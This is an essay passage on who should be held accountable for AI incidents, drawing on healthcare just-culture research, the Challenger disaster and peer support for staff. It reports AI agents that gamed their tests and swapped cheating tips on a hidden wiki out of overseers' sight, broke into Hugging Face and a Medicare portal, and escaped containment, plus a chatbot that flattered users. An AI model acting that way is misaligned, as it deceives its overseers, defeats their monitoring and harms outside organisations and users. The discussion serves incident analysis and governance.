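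The argument for personal consequences may apply better to Vanderbilt's handling of the death. Whoever decided what to tell the regulators and the medical examiner had more time to think than Vaught did at the cabinet. Public accounts do not identify those people or explain their reasons, so it would be unfair to assume that they lied. But an investigator who wanted to hold individuals answerable for their choices should have been at least as interested in those decisions as in the misread vial.

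### Two changes to Grok

In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice blamed a scandal over its chatbot Grok on someone acting without approval. Both cases involved the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation.

In February, users found that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who led its engineering, wrote on X that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. He described the employee as a recent hire from OpenAI who "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and said that Musk had not been involved. xAI reversed the change after users pointed it out. Babuschkin thought this showed that the system was working, because xAI let users see the prompt.

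He did not name the employee, but colleagues could probably guess who it was. He also did not explain why a newcomer could change a public product's instructions alone, which is the more useful question. He mentioned no rule against it, and if there was none, the employee may have shown only poor judgement.

On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification", made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time that day, which directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. This time the company's statement did not give the responsible person's name, job or motive, or mention any discipline.

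xAI was more forthcoming about its own controls. It admitted that the change had circumvented its existing review process, and promised extra checks so that employees could not alter the prompt without review. It also said it would publish Grok's prompts and set up a monitoring team that worked around the clock. The promise of extra checks implies that in May, three months after the first scandal, one person could still get a change past review. xAI may have tightened its process after February and found that it wasn't tight enough. Either way, blaming a new employee's grasp of company culture had not solved the problem.

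If someone deliberately bypassed a review in May, a personal penalty would be easier to defend than it was in February, but xAI has published too little for outsiders to know whether anyone did. The person might have had emergency access or instructions from someone senior, and "unauthorized" is the company's own description.

### Which AI practices are settled enough?

Reviewing changes to a live product is probably the AI practice that comes closest to meeting Wachter and Pronovost's conditions. Software companies have required a second person's approval for decades, it takes little time, and engineers know why it matters. Computer records also make these reviews much easier to audit than hand-washing. Someone who understands the rule and repeatedly gets round it has little excuse. But an AI developer can often use software to make skipping review impossible, which would be better than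 waiting to punish people who do it.

Checking that a test machine is really offline is a plausible next candidate for individual accountability. The check takes little effort, and Anthropic's incidents in 2026 showed what can happen without it. But it may have been nobody's job at the time, in which case penalising someone for missing it would have been unfair. Once a developer has assigned the check, trained people to do it and built it into the launch process, repeated failure to do it would be a fair reason for discipline.

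Deciding whether to stop a run is a poor candidate for blame-free treatment, as a case in Wachter's 2012 article suggests. A man hit his head playing basketball, and a neurologist at a larger hospital twice refused to accept him as a patient. After another doctor there admitted him, the neurologist was told by telephone that the man was getting worse, and said he would see him in the morning. The man died overnight of a stroke. Wachter considered the neurologist's refusal to come in to be a personal failing.

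The neurologist's decision resembles the advice of OpenAI's on-call staff on 27 June 2026 that the ExploitGym run did not need to stop. In both cases, someone with relevant expertise heard about signs of trouble and decided that they could wait. But OpenAI's responders had far less experience of such situations than doctors have of patients who deteriorate after a head injury. Even so, the neurologist had some excuse, because colleagues had misread the brain scan as normal. Wachter's six conditions would not clearly cover the neurologist either, since they suit a routine practice that someone can audit and not a judgement about one unusual case.

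Penalties suit lapses in hand hygiene because staff have many chances to clean their hands every day. A hospital can warn someone, watch for improvement and penalise them only if the lapses continue, usually before it could connect any one lapse to a death. AI developers could do the same for routine work, such as running pre-run checks or answering alerts on time. This approach does not work for an incident as serious as an agent escaping, because a developer cannot wait for the same engineer to let it happen several times.

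Some AI companies have already repeated their failures. Anthropic exposed Claude Code's source code in both 2025 and 2026, and more than once let training act on its models' written reasoning. xAI had two unapproved prompt changes in three months. Nothing published shows that the same employee was responsible each time, so penalising an employee for the latest failure might well punish a first offence. Managers who were there both times may be the ones who ignored the earlier warning.

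## The case for blaming those who set the incentives

On this view, most of the fault for a developer's incidents lies with its executives and board, and with the competition they have chosen to enter. Executives and directors set the deadlines and rewards, and they gain the most when a model ships early. Managers work towards goals that somebody above them set, and an engineer who skips a check may be working to a timetable she had no say in.

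Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) object in *Unsafe at any AUC* that Reason's Swiss cheese model treats the holes in an organisation's defences as random, when risk depends on how the organisation is built. One decision at the top can open several holes at once. If an executive brings a launch forward by a month, the team may test less, fewer people may be on call, and everyone has a reason not to stop a run. Fixing one of these problems doesn't remove the deadline pressure behind the others.

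Kroll and colleagues cite Boeing's 737 MAX airliner. They write that Boeing, under business pressure, suppressed many safety activities around a new subsystem and argued to regulators that the subsystem's success in a military aircraft was enough evidence. Two crashes killed 346 people. US prosecutors charged only one individual, a technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

### How NASA came to accept a damaged seal

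*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, is the classic study of how an organisation gets used to danger. She used the term "normalisation of deviance" to describe how people come to treat a departure from their own expectations as normal because nothing terrible has happened so far.

The space shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and two rubber O-rings, a main one and a backup, sealed each joint. The designers expected that hot gas would never damage the rings. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, it burned into one. Vaughan found that NASA and Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, went through the same sequence again and again:

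1. Engineers found a sign of possible danger.
2. They formally acknowledged that the risk had grown.
3. They reviewed the evidence.
4. They formally accepted the risk, because they believed they understood the cause or had a margin of safety.
5. The shuttle flew.

NASA then treated each safe return as evidence that slightly more damage was acceptable. By 1984 it officially tolerated some erosion of the main ring, since tests had shown that a ring could lose far more and still seal. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, engineers found soot behind a main ring, which meant gas had got past it. On a flight that April, a main ring failed to seal and the backup began to erode. NASA's booster manager formally restricted further launches because of the problem, then waived the restriction before every flight that followed.

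On 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA managers challenged their data, which were thin and included a leak on a warm day. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, and one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company dropped its objection. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch the next morning, killing all seven people aboard. The senior officials who gave final approval did not know about the engineers' advice.

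Vaughan found that the managers had followed nearly all the safety rules and had reached a terrible decision in small, properly documented steps. She had expected to find that they broke the rules to keep to the schedule. She traced the schedule pressure to NASA's top administrators, Congress and the White House, who had promised a cheap, routine transport service without paying for one. Several of the managers left NASA afterwards, but the pressure remained. In 2003, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and seven more people after getting used to foam striking the spacecraft during launch.

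AISI's outdated judgement about internet access and the advice of OpenAI's responders on 27 June resemble parts of this sequence, but one or two such decisions don't establish a pattern. To show that deviance had become normal at OpenAI, an investigator would need a record of earlier alerts during hacking tests and how staff responded to each one.

### The problem of many hands

Even when the fault clearly lies above front-line staff, it can be hard to say who is responsible. Dennis Thompson, an American political theorist, called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. So many people contribute to a decision that each can truthfully point to somebody else, and no one is held responsible.

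Thompson would judge each individual by whether something they did or failed to do contributed to the result, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them. He was fairly strict about ignorance, holding that leaders are not excused if they should have realised that mistakes of that sort were likely, even if they did not foresee the particular one. He rejected blaming whoever holds the highest office, because that ignores what the person could have known or changed. He also rejected blaming the whole organisation, because that treats the official who objected the same as the one who overruled her.

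This argument is relevant to the OpenAI leaders who, according to the company, did not know about the message board that some of their staff had seen. If the people who designed the reporting lines had reason to expect that such news would not reach the leaders, they share the fault, even though they never saw an alert.

### The release of a flattering model

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is an unusually well-documented case of a company deciding whether to trust a vague warning or good numbers. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. By then the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

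OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy, or excessive flattery, in check. Before the launch, the model did well on automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Their approval was weak evidence, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval. No test in the launch process tracked sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

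Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. They worried mainly about its tone and style, and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold the update back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users had responded well, and has since described that decision as "the wrong call".

This was an evaluation failure of both kinds, since the tests were misleading and OpenAI did not act on a warning. The warning was vague, so its importance is easier to see in hindsight, but the testers deserve credit for giving it. Whoever decided what could stop a launch is more at fault. The safety tests that could do so focused mostly on malicious users, and a popularity score could outweigh a tester's unease. OpenAI's account uses "we" throughout, so outsiders cannot tell whether an executive or a product team made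 the decision. The case supports blaming leaders for rewarding popularity, but it is not evidence that a race caused the release, because the account mentions no deadline or rival.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the numbers look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes offer early versions to volunteers. The promise to add sycophancy tests is the easiest to check, and OpenAI kept it. Its safety report on GPT-5 in August 2025 included sycophancy scores. Outsiders can't easily find out whether a tester's unease has stopped a launch since.

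The promises also concerned launches, whereas the 2026 breaches happened during training and internal testing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers reporting incidents to outsiders and who is responsible for managing risk, so the company had written policies on both by about the time its agents started leaving notes for one another.

### Who decides when to tell outsiders

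An on-call engineer may be able to stop a run, but she does not normally decide when her employer tells a foreign government that it has been hacked. Two such disclosures were delayed in 2026, which raises the question of who decided their timing.

For about two months, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German website, to swap tips on cheating in their tests. *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) reports that two outside researchers found about 15,000 of the agents' edits by searching the open web. OpenAI already knew about the incident. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company confirmed it only after Reuters broke the story on 4 September. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had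 pressured anyone, but that denial did not address the claim about executives.

Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach to ask whether it knew of similar cases. According to Ryan, the company refused to answer, which was also not a decision for an on-call engineer.

OpenAI argued that the wiki incident resembled cases it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such behaviour. It has a point about the standard. The EU code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that a wiki full of agents doesn't clearly fit either category. However, a company can disclose an incident even if no standard requires it to.

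The Australian case is better documented, because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and messages. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. It told the agency responsible on 10 September, 29 days later, by emailing an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public.

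OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating so that it could give a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The company accepts that it should have shared its early findings sooner. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, that September. Marles says Altman did not mention the breach. It is not publicly known whether Altman knew about it.

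The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The government was also slow. Its staff did not open the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for its handling of the response.

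No public document identifies who chose to wait. The email came from the security team, which may have been following its usual practice. But a practice of telling victims nothing until an investigation is complete is a policy about what the company owes outsiders, and its leaders are responsible for setting or correcting such policies.

OpenAI was much quicker to tell Hugging Face, which had already announced a breach. In the wiki and Medicare cases, OpenAI could stay silent because the outside world did not yet know about them. One would expect this pattern from a company protecting its reputation, but also from a security team with an enormous backlog.

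OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* followed on 16 September, with reports on six cases. The framework is voluntary. OpenAI also introduced a process for staff to report safety issues internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). By early October, OpenAI had alerted more than 100 outside organisations to misaligned activity by its agents.

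### The Treasury secretary and the investigators

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, is the most prominent person to blame OpenAI's leaders. On 21 September he told CNBC that the Hugging Face breach was "the responsibility of the OpenAI management, not a bunch of agents". *Treasury Secretary Says OpenAI Managers Are to Blame for Hugging Face Breach* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that he also refused to relieve the companies of liability, and *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) also covers his refusal to act as a "liability shield". On 3 October he repeated that AI companies must take responsibility for their risks, according to *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026).

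Bessent had political reasons to say this. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just called on the government to slow AI development, and President Trump had dismissed the idea as a "hoax". Blaming management let the administration reject new limits without seeming relaxed about the breach. Bessent could still be right about who was responsible. But when CNBC asked about enforcement, he answered vaguely that it would be a matter for an AI "czar" Trump intended to appoint.

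The Senate and Alabama's attorney general were looking into OpenAI by September. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports two more inquiries from around the start of October. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent OpenAI a subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents, and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, began investigating safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. In early October these inquiries were still gathering information, and none had announced a penalty.

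OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before an Australian parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Altman did not attend, and *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) treats his absence as a way of limiting publicity. The Australian government now plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. The European Commission may act sooner. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission intends to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as this month.

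### What the firm pays

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model for breaking the EU AI Act intentionally or through negligence. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's duties include reporting serious incidents. The agents began using the wiki before that date, but OpenAI's public silence lasted into September, so the date the company filed its report to the Commission may matter. The Commission has confirmed receiving a report but would not say when it arrived.

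California's SB 53 is much milder. The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. The law counts a developer as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so one violation costs a large developer less than 0.2 per cent of its annual revenue. A developer is liable if it fails to publish a required document, makes certain false statements about its risks, fails to report a critical safety incident or breaks its own safety framework. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog called the Midas Project, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover events like the wiki incident.

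Both penalties fall on the company, so shareholders bear the cost while the executive who made the decision may lose nothing. British rules, by contrast, have since 2016 required banks to name a senior manager responsible for each important function, and regulators can fine that person for failing to take reasonable steps. In 2023 they fined the former chief information officer of TSB, a British bank, £81,620 over a botched computer migration, because he had not made sure that a supplier was ready. Naming the manager in advance deals with the problem of many hands by settling who is responsible before anything goes wrong. An AI developer could name the executive responsible for containment in the same way, even without a law requiring it.

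*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from news reports. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and operated the system drew little or no formal response, even though the company was identifiable. The paper also found tentative signs that organisations get more substantive responses than individual users do. Because journalists choose which incidents to cover, these patterns may not hold for AI incidents in general.

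### "If we slow down, someone else won't"

Blaming competition can excuse the people who chose to compete. An executive who says that the race forced a decision is making the same excuse as an engineer who blames the process, but the executive had far more power to act differently. Thompson did not accept the excuse that somebody else would have done it anyway. Even if the harm would have happened regardless, the person who makes this excuse still did it.

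Defenders of the executives can reply that a company that slows down alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival, and that only governments can slow everyone. Altman and Elon Musk both publicly agreed with Amodei's call for government action. Others suspected their motives, including Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to most of the large developers. He argued that they were using doomsday scenarios to get round existing laws on computer intrusion and damages. Huang is not neutral either, because he profits from fast development.

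The argument about rivals explains the overall pace of development much better than it explains the particular failings of 2026. OpenAI would not have fallen behind its rivals by emailing the Australian government in August, or by making clear who could stop a run. Leaders can fairly ask for common rules on speed and still answer for not taking steps they could easily have taken alone.

### Would heavy fines keep companies quiet?

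The other main objection is that companies will try to hide incidents that could bring them large fines. OpenAI's disclosures about Hugging Face did bring it subpoenas and a Senate inquiry, and its competitors will have noticed.

The usual reply is to penalise concealment more than the incident. SB 53 already does this to some extent, because a developer can be liable for failing to report an incident but not merely for having one. But the penalty has to be large to work. If disclosing an incident would cost a company $10 million in lost business, and outsiders have a one-in-five chance of discovering it anyway, then staying silent has an expected cost of $2 million plus a fifth of any fine for concealment. The fine would have to exceed $40 million to make disclosure cheaper, and SB 53 allows at most $1 million.

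A fine on that scale would be easier to justify for deliberate silence than for a first mistake, and a regulator could reduce it for a company that came forward promptly. If the chance of discovery rose to four in five, a fine of $2.5 million would be enough. Regulators could move closer to that level by inspecting developers' logs themselves instead of relying on researchers to search the web.

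## The case for repairing harm and supporting staff

When a regulator fines an AI developer, the money goes to a government and doesn't help the company that the developer's agents broke into or the engineer whose advice turned out badly. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher at Griffith University in Australia, thinks an organisation should attend to these people first. His approach, restorative just culture, borrows from restorative justice, which some schools and juvenile courts use to bring offenders together with the people they harmed.

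### Three questions

Dekker's (2024) *Restorative Just Culture Checklist* replaces the usual questions about which rule someone broke and how badly with three others: who is hurt, what do they need, and whose obligation is it to meet that need? Those hurt include the first victims, such as patients or customers, the staff involved, whom Dekker calls second victims, the organisation and the surrounding community. A patient may need information, compensation and reassurance that the same thing won't happen to someone else. A nurse may need emotional support and help getting back to work, and in return she should tell the truth about her part and help others learn from it.

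Dekker argues that sorting people by culpability gives the injured person no say, because the process takes place between the employee and the employer. Managers can also use it to get rid of people, and the more power someone has in an organisation, the fairer they tend to find its disciplinary system. Dekker adds that judging one person does not address the wider causes of an incident.

The complaint about the injured person is the strongest. If OpenAI had applied the NHS guide to the staff who responded on 27 June, Hugging Face would have had no part in the process, and even a fair result would not have told it which files the agents had copied. The complaint about wider causes is weaker, since NHS England already tells managers to examine the system before they single anyone out. An employer also has to decide whether someone can safely return to the same job, which is hard to do without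 judging their conduct.

### How a meeting runs

Organisations apply Dekker's checklist in different ways. *Restorative just culture significantly improves stakeholder inclusion, second victim experiences* (Turner, Sveticic and colleagues, 2022) describes the version used at a public mental health service on Australia's Gold Coast. Staff first apologise to the patient or family, ask for their account and answer their questions. A review team that includes the clinicians who treated the patient then asks the family what worries them and what they would change. The team reconstructs the patient's care and checks its findings. Senior staff decide what to do, and someone reports back to the family.

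Meetings can also repair trust among colleagues. In *Restorative Just Culture*, Boskeljon-Horst, Steinmetz and Dekker (2024) studied seven cases, mostly from the Dutch armed forces. In one, a commander doubted a pilot's judgement, heard his explanation and decided against a formal warning. That settled the matter between the two, but the rest of the squadron gossiped about the pilot for months. The commander then cancelled all flights and brought everyone together. The pilot apologised without being asked and promised to do all he could to keep people safe. His colleagues responded with understanding.

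A European airline in the same study has stricter rules. After a puzzling flight, the crew can watch a reconstruction of it with a host and a referee. The host comes from an independent department, usually the safety department, and the referee makes sure everyone follows the agreed process. The crew can ask anyone but the host to leave before they disclose something sensitive. Once they have taken part, the airline cannot discipline them over the flight, and nothing they disclose goes into a written report. An AI developer could copy most of this, but if an agent had entered another company's systems, that company would need a written report.

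None of the seven cases describes an injured outsider meeting the staff involved. In the closest case, two parents whose baby died after surgery talked to a retired surgeon from outside the hospital, which helped them accept the death. So these cases are better evidence that meetings can restore trust among colleagues than that they can reconcile staff with the people they hurt.

### What changed at Mersey Care

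The best-known attempt to run a large organisation this way is at Mersey Care, an NHS trust in north-west England that provides mental health and community services. In *Transforming organisational culture principles and practice of restorative just culture*, its chief executive and workforce director, Rafferty and Oates, recall asking senior clinicians what stopped people from being open. Half mentioned things like fear, blame, shame and dismissal. Over 18 months the trust stopped suspending staff unless there was evidence of a threat. It also removed judgemental language from its policies, gave colleagues the facts earlier to prevent rumours, and cut the time allowed for a first review of an incident from five working days to 72 hours.

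Kaur, de Boer and colleagues (2019), in *Restorative Just Culture*, compared the trust before and after the new policy. They spent nine days there, interviewed mostly senior staff and examined records from April 2014 to March 2018. Disciplinary and suspension cases in two operational units fell by 44 per cent, from 66 to 37. They also claim that dismissals fell, but give no separate count. Part of the fall in cases occurred because the trust had frozen most suspensions. The figure is good evidence that managers followed the new policy, but not that patients were safer.

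Other changes are hard to interpret. Requests for counselling rose from an average of 283 a year to 378, which could mean that staff felt freer to ask for help or that more of them needed it. Reports of adverse events rose by 7 to 18 per cent a year from 2014 to 2017. Kaur and colleagues take this as a sign of openness, assuming that the number of actual incidents stayed about the same, but the period begins before the new policies did.

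The paper is best known for its estimate that the new culture saved £2.5 million. Kaur and colleagues put the total savings at about £4 million a year in salaries and £1 million in legal and termination costs, and credited half of that to the new culture. They call this conservative, but they assumed the 50% share.

The salary figure is also doubtful. Salary costs averaged £157 million a year in the two years before the change and about £148 million in the two years after. The paper reports this difference of £9 million a year as £4 million, apparently by treating it as a two-year total. But most of the fall came in 2016–17, and by the following year the bill had risen back to £154 million. These figures exclude organisations that Mersey Care had taken over, which meant removing £44 million from the 2017–18 salary bill. An error of a tenth in that correction would be larger than the claimed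 saving.

A before-and-after comparison at one trust cannot separate the effect of the new culture from the effects of other changes at the time. For example, Mersey Care was also taking part in a national programme to retain staff, and there was no similar trust to compare it with. Dekker, Rafferty and Oates all co-wrote the paper. The approach may still have worked, but the £2.5 million is not a good reason to adopt it.

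### Later evidence

NHS England (2021) found that some parts of Mersey Care had adopted the new culture more than others and that the change was incomplete. Rafferty and Oates later reported that investigations and suspensions had kept falling while the workforce more than doubled, although they gave no counts. They also introduced a four-step framework in 2019, because staff, unions and managers wanted one. Unlike the decision trees that Rafferty and Oates dislike, it is meant to avoid formal investigations where possible. Still, its introduction suggests that three questions were not enough for managers handling cases every week.

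Some of Mersey Care's results may come simply from disciplining people less. *The last resort* describes a Welsh health board that tried to reserve formal investigations for serious misconduct and saw similar results.

The Gold Coast study is better in some ways because it surveyed ordinary clinical staff, about half of whom responded. Between 2017 and 2019, the share who feared disciplinary action fell from 34.9 to 27.3 per cent. The share who trusted the hospital to handle incidents fairly rose from 25.3 to 40.3 per cent, though most staff still didn't express trust. The service had also introduced a peer-support programme, so the survey cannot show which change helped.

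Reviews on the Gold Coast produced more recommendations after the change, and auditors rated the recommendations as stronger, though they still classed 61 per cent as weak. However, all 39 incidents reviewed before the change were in the most serious category, compared with 9 of the 19 reviewed afterwards, and it may be easier to find practical improvements after a less serious event.

Turner and colleagues did not measure what families thought of the process, which is a serious gap for an approach that begins by asking who is hurt. Records show that patients or carers were asked for input in only 11 of the 19 cases, although everyone who was asked agreed to give it. Dekker also co-wrote this study, so much of the evidence for his approach comes from teams that include him. The wider literature is also small. *Just culture in healthcare settings* (McKay, Innes and Hope, 2025) reviewed 23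 empirical studies across both ordinary and restorative just culture.

### The second victim

The idea that staff need help after an error is older than Dekker's checklist. Wu (2000), in *Medical error*, recalls that when he was a junior doctor, a colleague missed signs on a heart tracing that a patient needed emergency surgery. Other doctors repeatedly went over the case and judged the colleague incompetent. Wu secretly wondered whether he could have made the same mistake. He described patients as the first and obvious victims of medical errors, and called the doctors who make them the "second victims".

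Wu advised doctors to let a colleague who had made a mistake describe what happened, to avoid playing the mistake down, to admit to mistakes of their own and to ask how the colleague was coping. He also thought that doctors had a duty to tell the patient about the mistake, and that this should come before any discussion of what to do differently.

Scott, Hirschinger and colleagues (2009), in *The natural history of recovery for the healthcare provider "second victim"*, interviewed 31 staff at the University of Missouri's health system who had been through such an event. They identified six stages of recovery:

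1. Chaos and accident response: the person works out what has happened, often while still treating the patient, and may be too distracted to carry on.
2. Intrusive reflections: they replay the event and keep asking "what if".
3. Restoring personal integrity: they look for support from someone they trust, and worry about gossip and whether colleagues will trust them again.
4. Enduring the inquisition: they answer the institution's questions and fear for their job or licence.
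5. Obtaining emotional first aid: they seek help, often without knowing whom they can safely talk to.
6. Moving on: they drop out of the role, survive while still troubled by the event, or thrive by making something good come of it.

The first three stages can overlap. Of the 31 people, 24 reported frustration, 20 a loss of confidence and 16 extreme fatigue. Scott and colleagues' description of the path as "largely predictable" is too strong, because they interviewed volunteers at one institution, once each and on average 14 months after the event, and showed them a list of symptoms to choose from. The stages usefully describe what people remember, but the researchers did not follow anyone from one stage to the next.

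Larger reviews confirm that distress is common. In *Psychological and psychosomatic symptoms of second victims of adverse events*, Busch, Moretti and colleagues (2020) pooled 18 studies, by AHRQ PSNet's count. They estimated that 72 per cent of second victims felt regret or remorse, 70 per cent distress, 56 per cent fear of future errors and 51 per cent guilt, and that 35 per cent had trouble sleeping. Some of these estimates are rough, and the plausible range for fear of future errors is 34 to 75 per cent.

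These rates describe people researchers had already counted as second victims, so they probably overstate how many people suffer after an error. *The relationship between medical error and Second Victimization symptomatology* combined 13 studies of 10,480 healthcare workers and estimated that about 40 per cent became second victims after an error. The risk was higher when the patient suffered more serious harm.

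Kimberly Hiatt's case often comes up in discussions of what employers owe such staff. Hiatt was an experienced nurse at Seattle Children's Hospital. In September 2010 she gave a critically ill baby ten times the intended dose of calcium chloride and reported the mistake at once. The baby died days later, though it was uncertain how far the overdose contributed. The hospital dismissed Hiatt, and the state's nursing regulator placed her on probation. She died by suicide in April 2011.

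Suicide rarely has a single cause, and nobody can establish what part the error or the dismissal played in her death, so it should not be treated as proof of what discipline does to people. But suspension or dismissal cuts someone off from their colleagues just when they may need them, which is reason enough for an employer to make sure somebody stays in touch.

### How peer support works

In a 2007 survey at the University of Missouri's health system, almost one in seven staff said that a safety event in the past year had left them with problems such as anxiety, depression or doubts about doing their job. Of these, 68 per cent had received no support from the institution. Scott and her colleagues responded by setting up forYOU, a programme with three levels of support. Supervisors and colleagues on the ward learn to notice when someone is struggling and to check on them. Trained volunteers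 who do similar jobs offer one-to-one conversations and group meetings. People who need more help go to professionals such as counsellors or chaplains.

Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore began a similar programme, RISE (Resilience in Stressful Events), in 2011, with Wu among its founders. Staff can page a trained peer at any hour. The peer calls back quickly and arranges to meet, then listens and suggests further help if necessary. The conversation is confidential and separate from any investigation, so the peer asks how the person is coping rather than what went wrong.

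Evaluations of RISE are encouraging but weak. The programme received 119 calls in its first 52 months. Its volunteers thought they had met the caller's needs in most cases, but they were judging their own work. A 2020 cost model, which Wu co-wrote, put the savings at more than $20,000 for each nurse who used the programme, but this figure depended on estimates of how many nurses would otherwise have quit or taken time off.

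*Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents* (Kyriakeli, Tsara and colleagues, 2026), the most recent review, covers 44 studies published since 2021. Staff with more support generally reported less distress and a better recovery. But most of the studies surveyed people only once, so staff who were less distressed may have remembered their employers more favourably. Structured programmes were practical and popular and had some good short-term results, but according to the review, nobody has established that they work.

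An employer can offer someone a conversation with a trained colleague without waiting for better evidence, because it costs little and is unlikely to do harm. But these studies don't contain the kind of evidence needed to claim that peer support makes patients safer.

### Who is the victim?

Some families of patients who died strongly object to calling staff "second victims". Clarkson, Haskell and two colleagues (2019), who had each lost a child or parent after errors in care, wrote in *Abandon the term "second victim"* that they knew who the real victims were "because we arranged their funerals and buried them". They support care for staff, but argue that victims bear no responsibility for what happened to them, so professionals who use the word about themselves suggest that the harm was bad luck.

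They also pointed out that research on staff had grown while harmed families still received little study or support. Some writers had even begun to call the hospital a "third victim".

Several doctors and researchers replied in the same journal. In *Supporting doctors who make mistakes*, Lawton, Johnson and colleagues (2019) agreed that the system often fails families, not least by excluding them from investigations. But they had rarely met a professional who did not punish themselves after harming a patient, and some went on to order needless tests or check things obsessively. They thought this justified the word "victim" until someone found a better one, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Why this patient safety advocate argues it's time to stop using "second victim"*. Gómez-Durán, Tolchinsky and colleagues (2019), who work on support programmes for doctors in Barcelona, argued in *Neglecting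 the "second victim" will not help harmed patients* that the term had been good for everyone and need not diminish the patients' tragedies.

The families have the better argument against the word "victim", but the doctors make a good case that staff need help. A hospital can offer the same help to "affected staff", a phrase that leaves open whether they were at fault. The case for changing the term is even stronger at an AI developer, because if OpenAI called itself a victim of the Hugging Face breach, it would be claiming sympathy for something its own agents did.

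### After a containment failure

The second-victim studies above all concern healthcare workers, not staff at AI developers. *Reckoning with the harm we do* (DeVita, 2023) presented research on harm and trauma among technology workers. Their on-call shifts are more like those at an AI developer, but these workers did not necessarily work on AI. The discussion below therefore applies Dekker's questions to AI developers and does not report research findings.

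Hugging Face was the most obvious injured party in July 2026, and its staff had to fight off an intruder they could not identify. Other people are easier to overlook. Whoever looks after the German wiki was left with the agents' edits, and the maintainer who rejected the AISI agents' code had to spend time on it. Investigators applying a culpability test would probably never consider these people, because the harm to them has little bearing on whether an engineer was reckless.

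When an incident affects an outside company, the developer should quickly tell someone there who can act on the news, and should explain what the agents read, copied or changed. It should delete any copies once investigators no longer need them, and let the company correct the account of the incident before publication. OpenAI notified Hugging Face promptly, but its email about the Medicare breach came late.

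The developer should also pay for the clean-up. If ten engineers at the injured company each spent two weeks on it, at $150 an hour, the work would cost about $120,000. A large developer could easily afford that, and could pay without first deciding which of its employees was at fault.

On-call responders need support while the incident is still under way. Scott and colleagues found that clinicians were often too shaken to think clearly and were glad when others took over. At an AI developer, the person who has just realised that an agent has escaped its controls may also be expected to spend the rest of the night containing it. Sending a second responder is kind and makes another mistake less likely.

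Next, the responder needs to know what will happen to their job and whom they may talk to. Some of the clinicians in Missouri misunderstood the privacy rules and thought they could not tell even their spouses why they were upset. AI staff may have confidentiality agreements, and after the summer of 2026 some may also have had to think about subpoenas. A developer should tell staff in writing what they can discuss, and pay for a lawyer who represents them rather than the company. Peer supporters should avoid discussing the details of the event, since a court might order them to repeat what they heard.

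The responder may later want to help with the repairs. Several people in Scott's study said that safety work had helped them enjoy their jobs again. Someone who misread an alert in June would know better than most how to write a clearer one. The responder may also be fine, and should be free to decline support. An escaped agent that injures nobody is probably easier to live with than a patient's death, although the responder's decisions are more likely than a nurse's to be reported in the international press.

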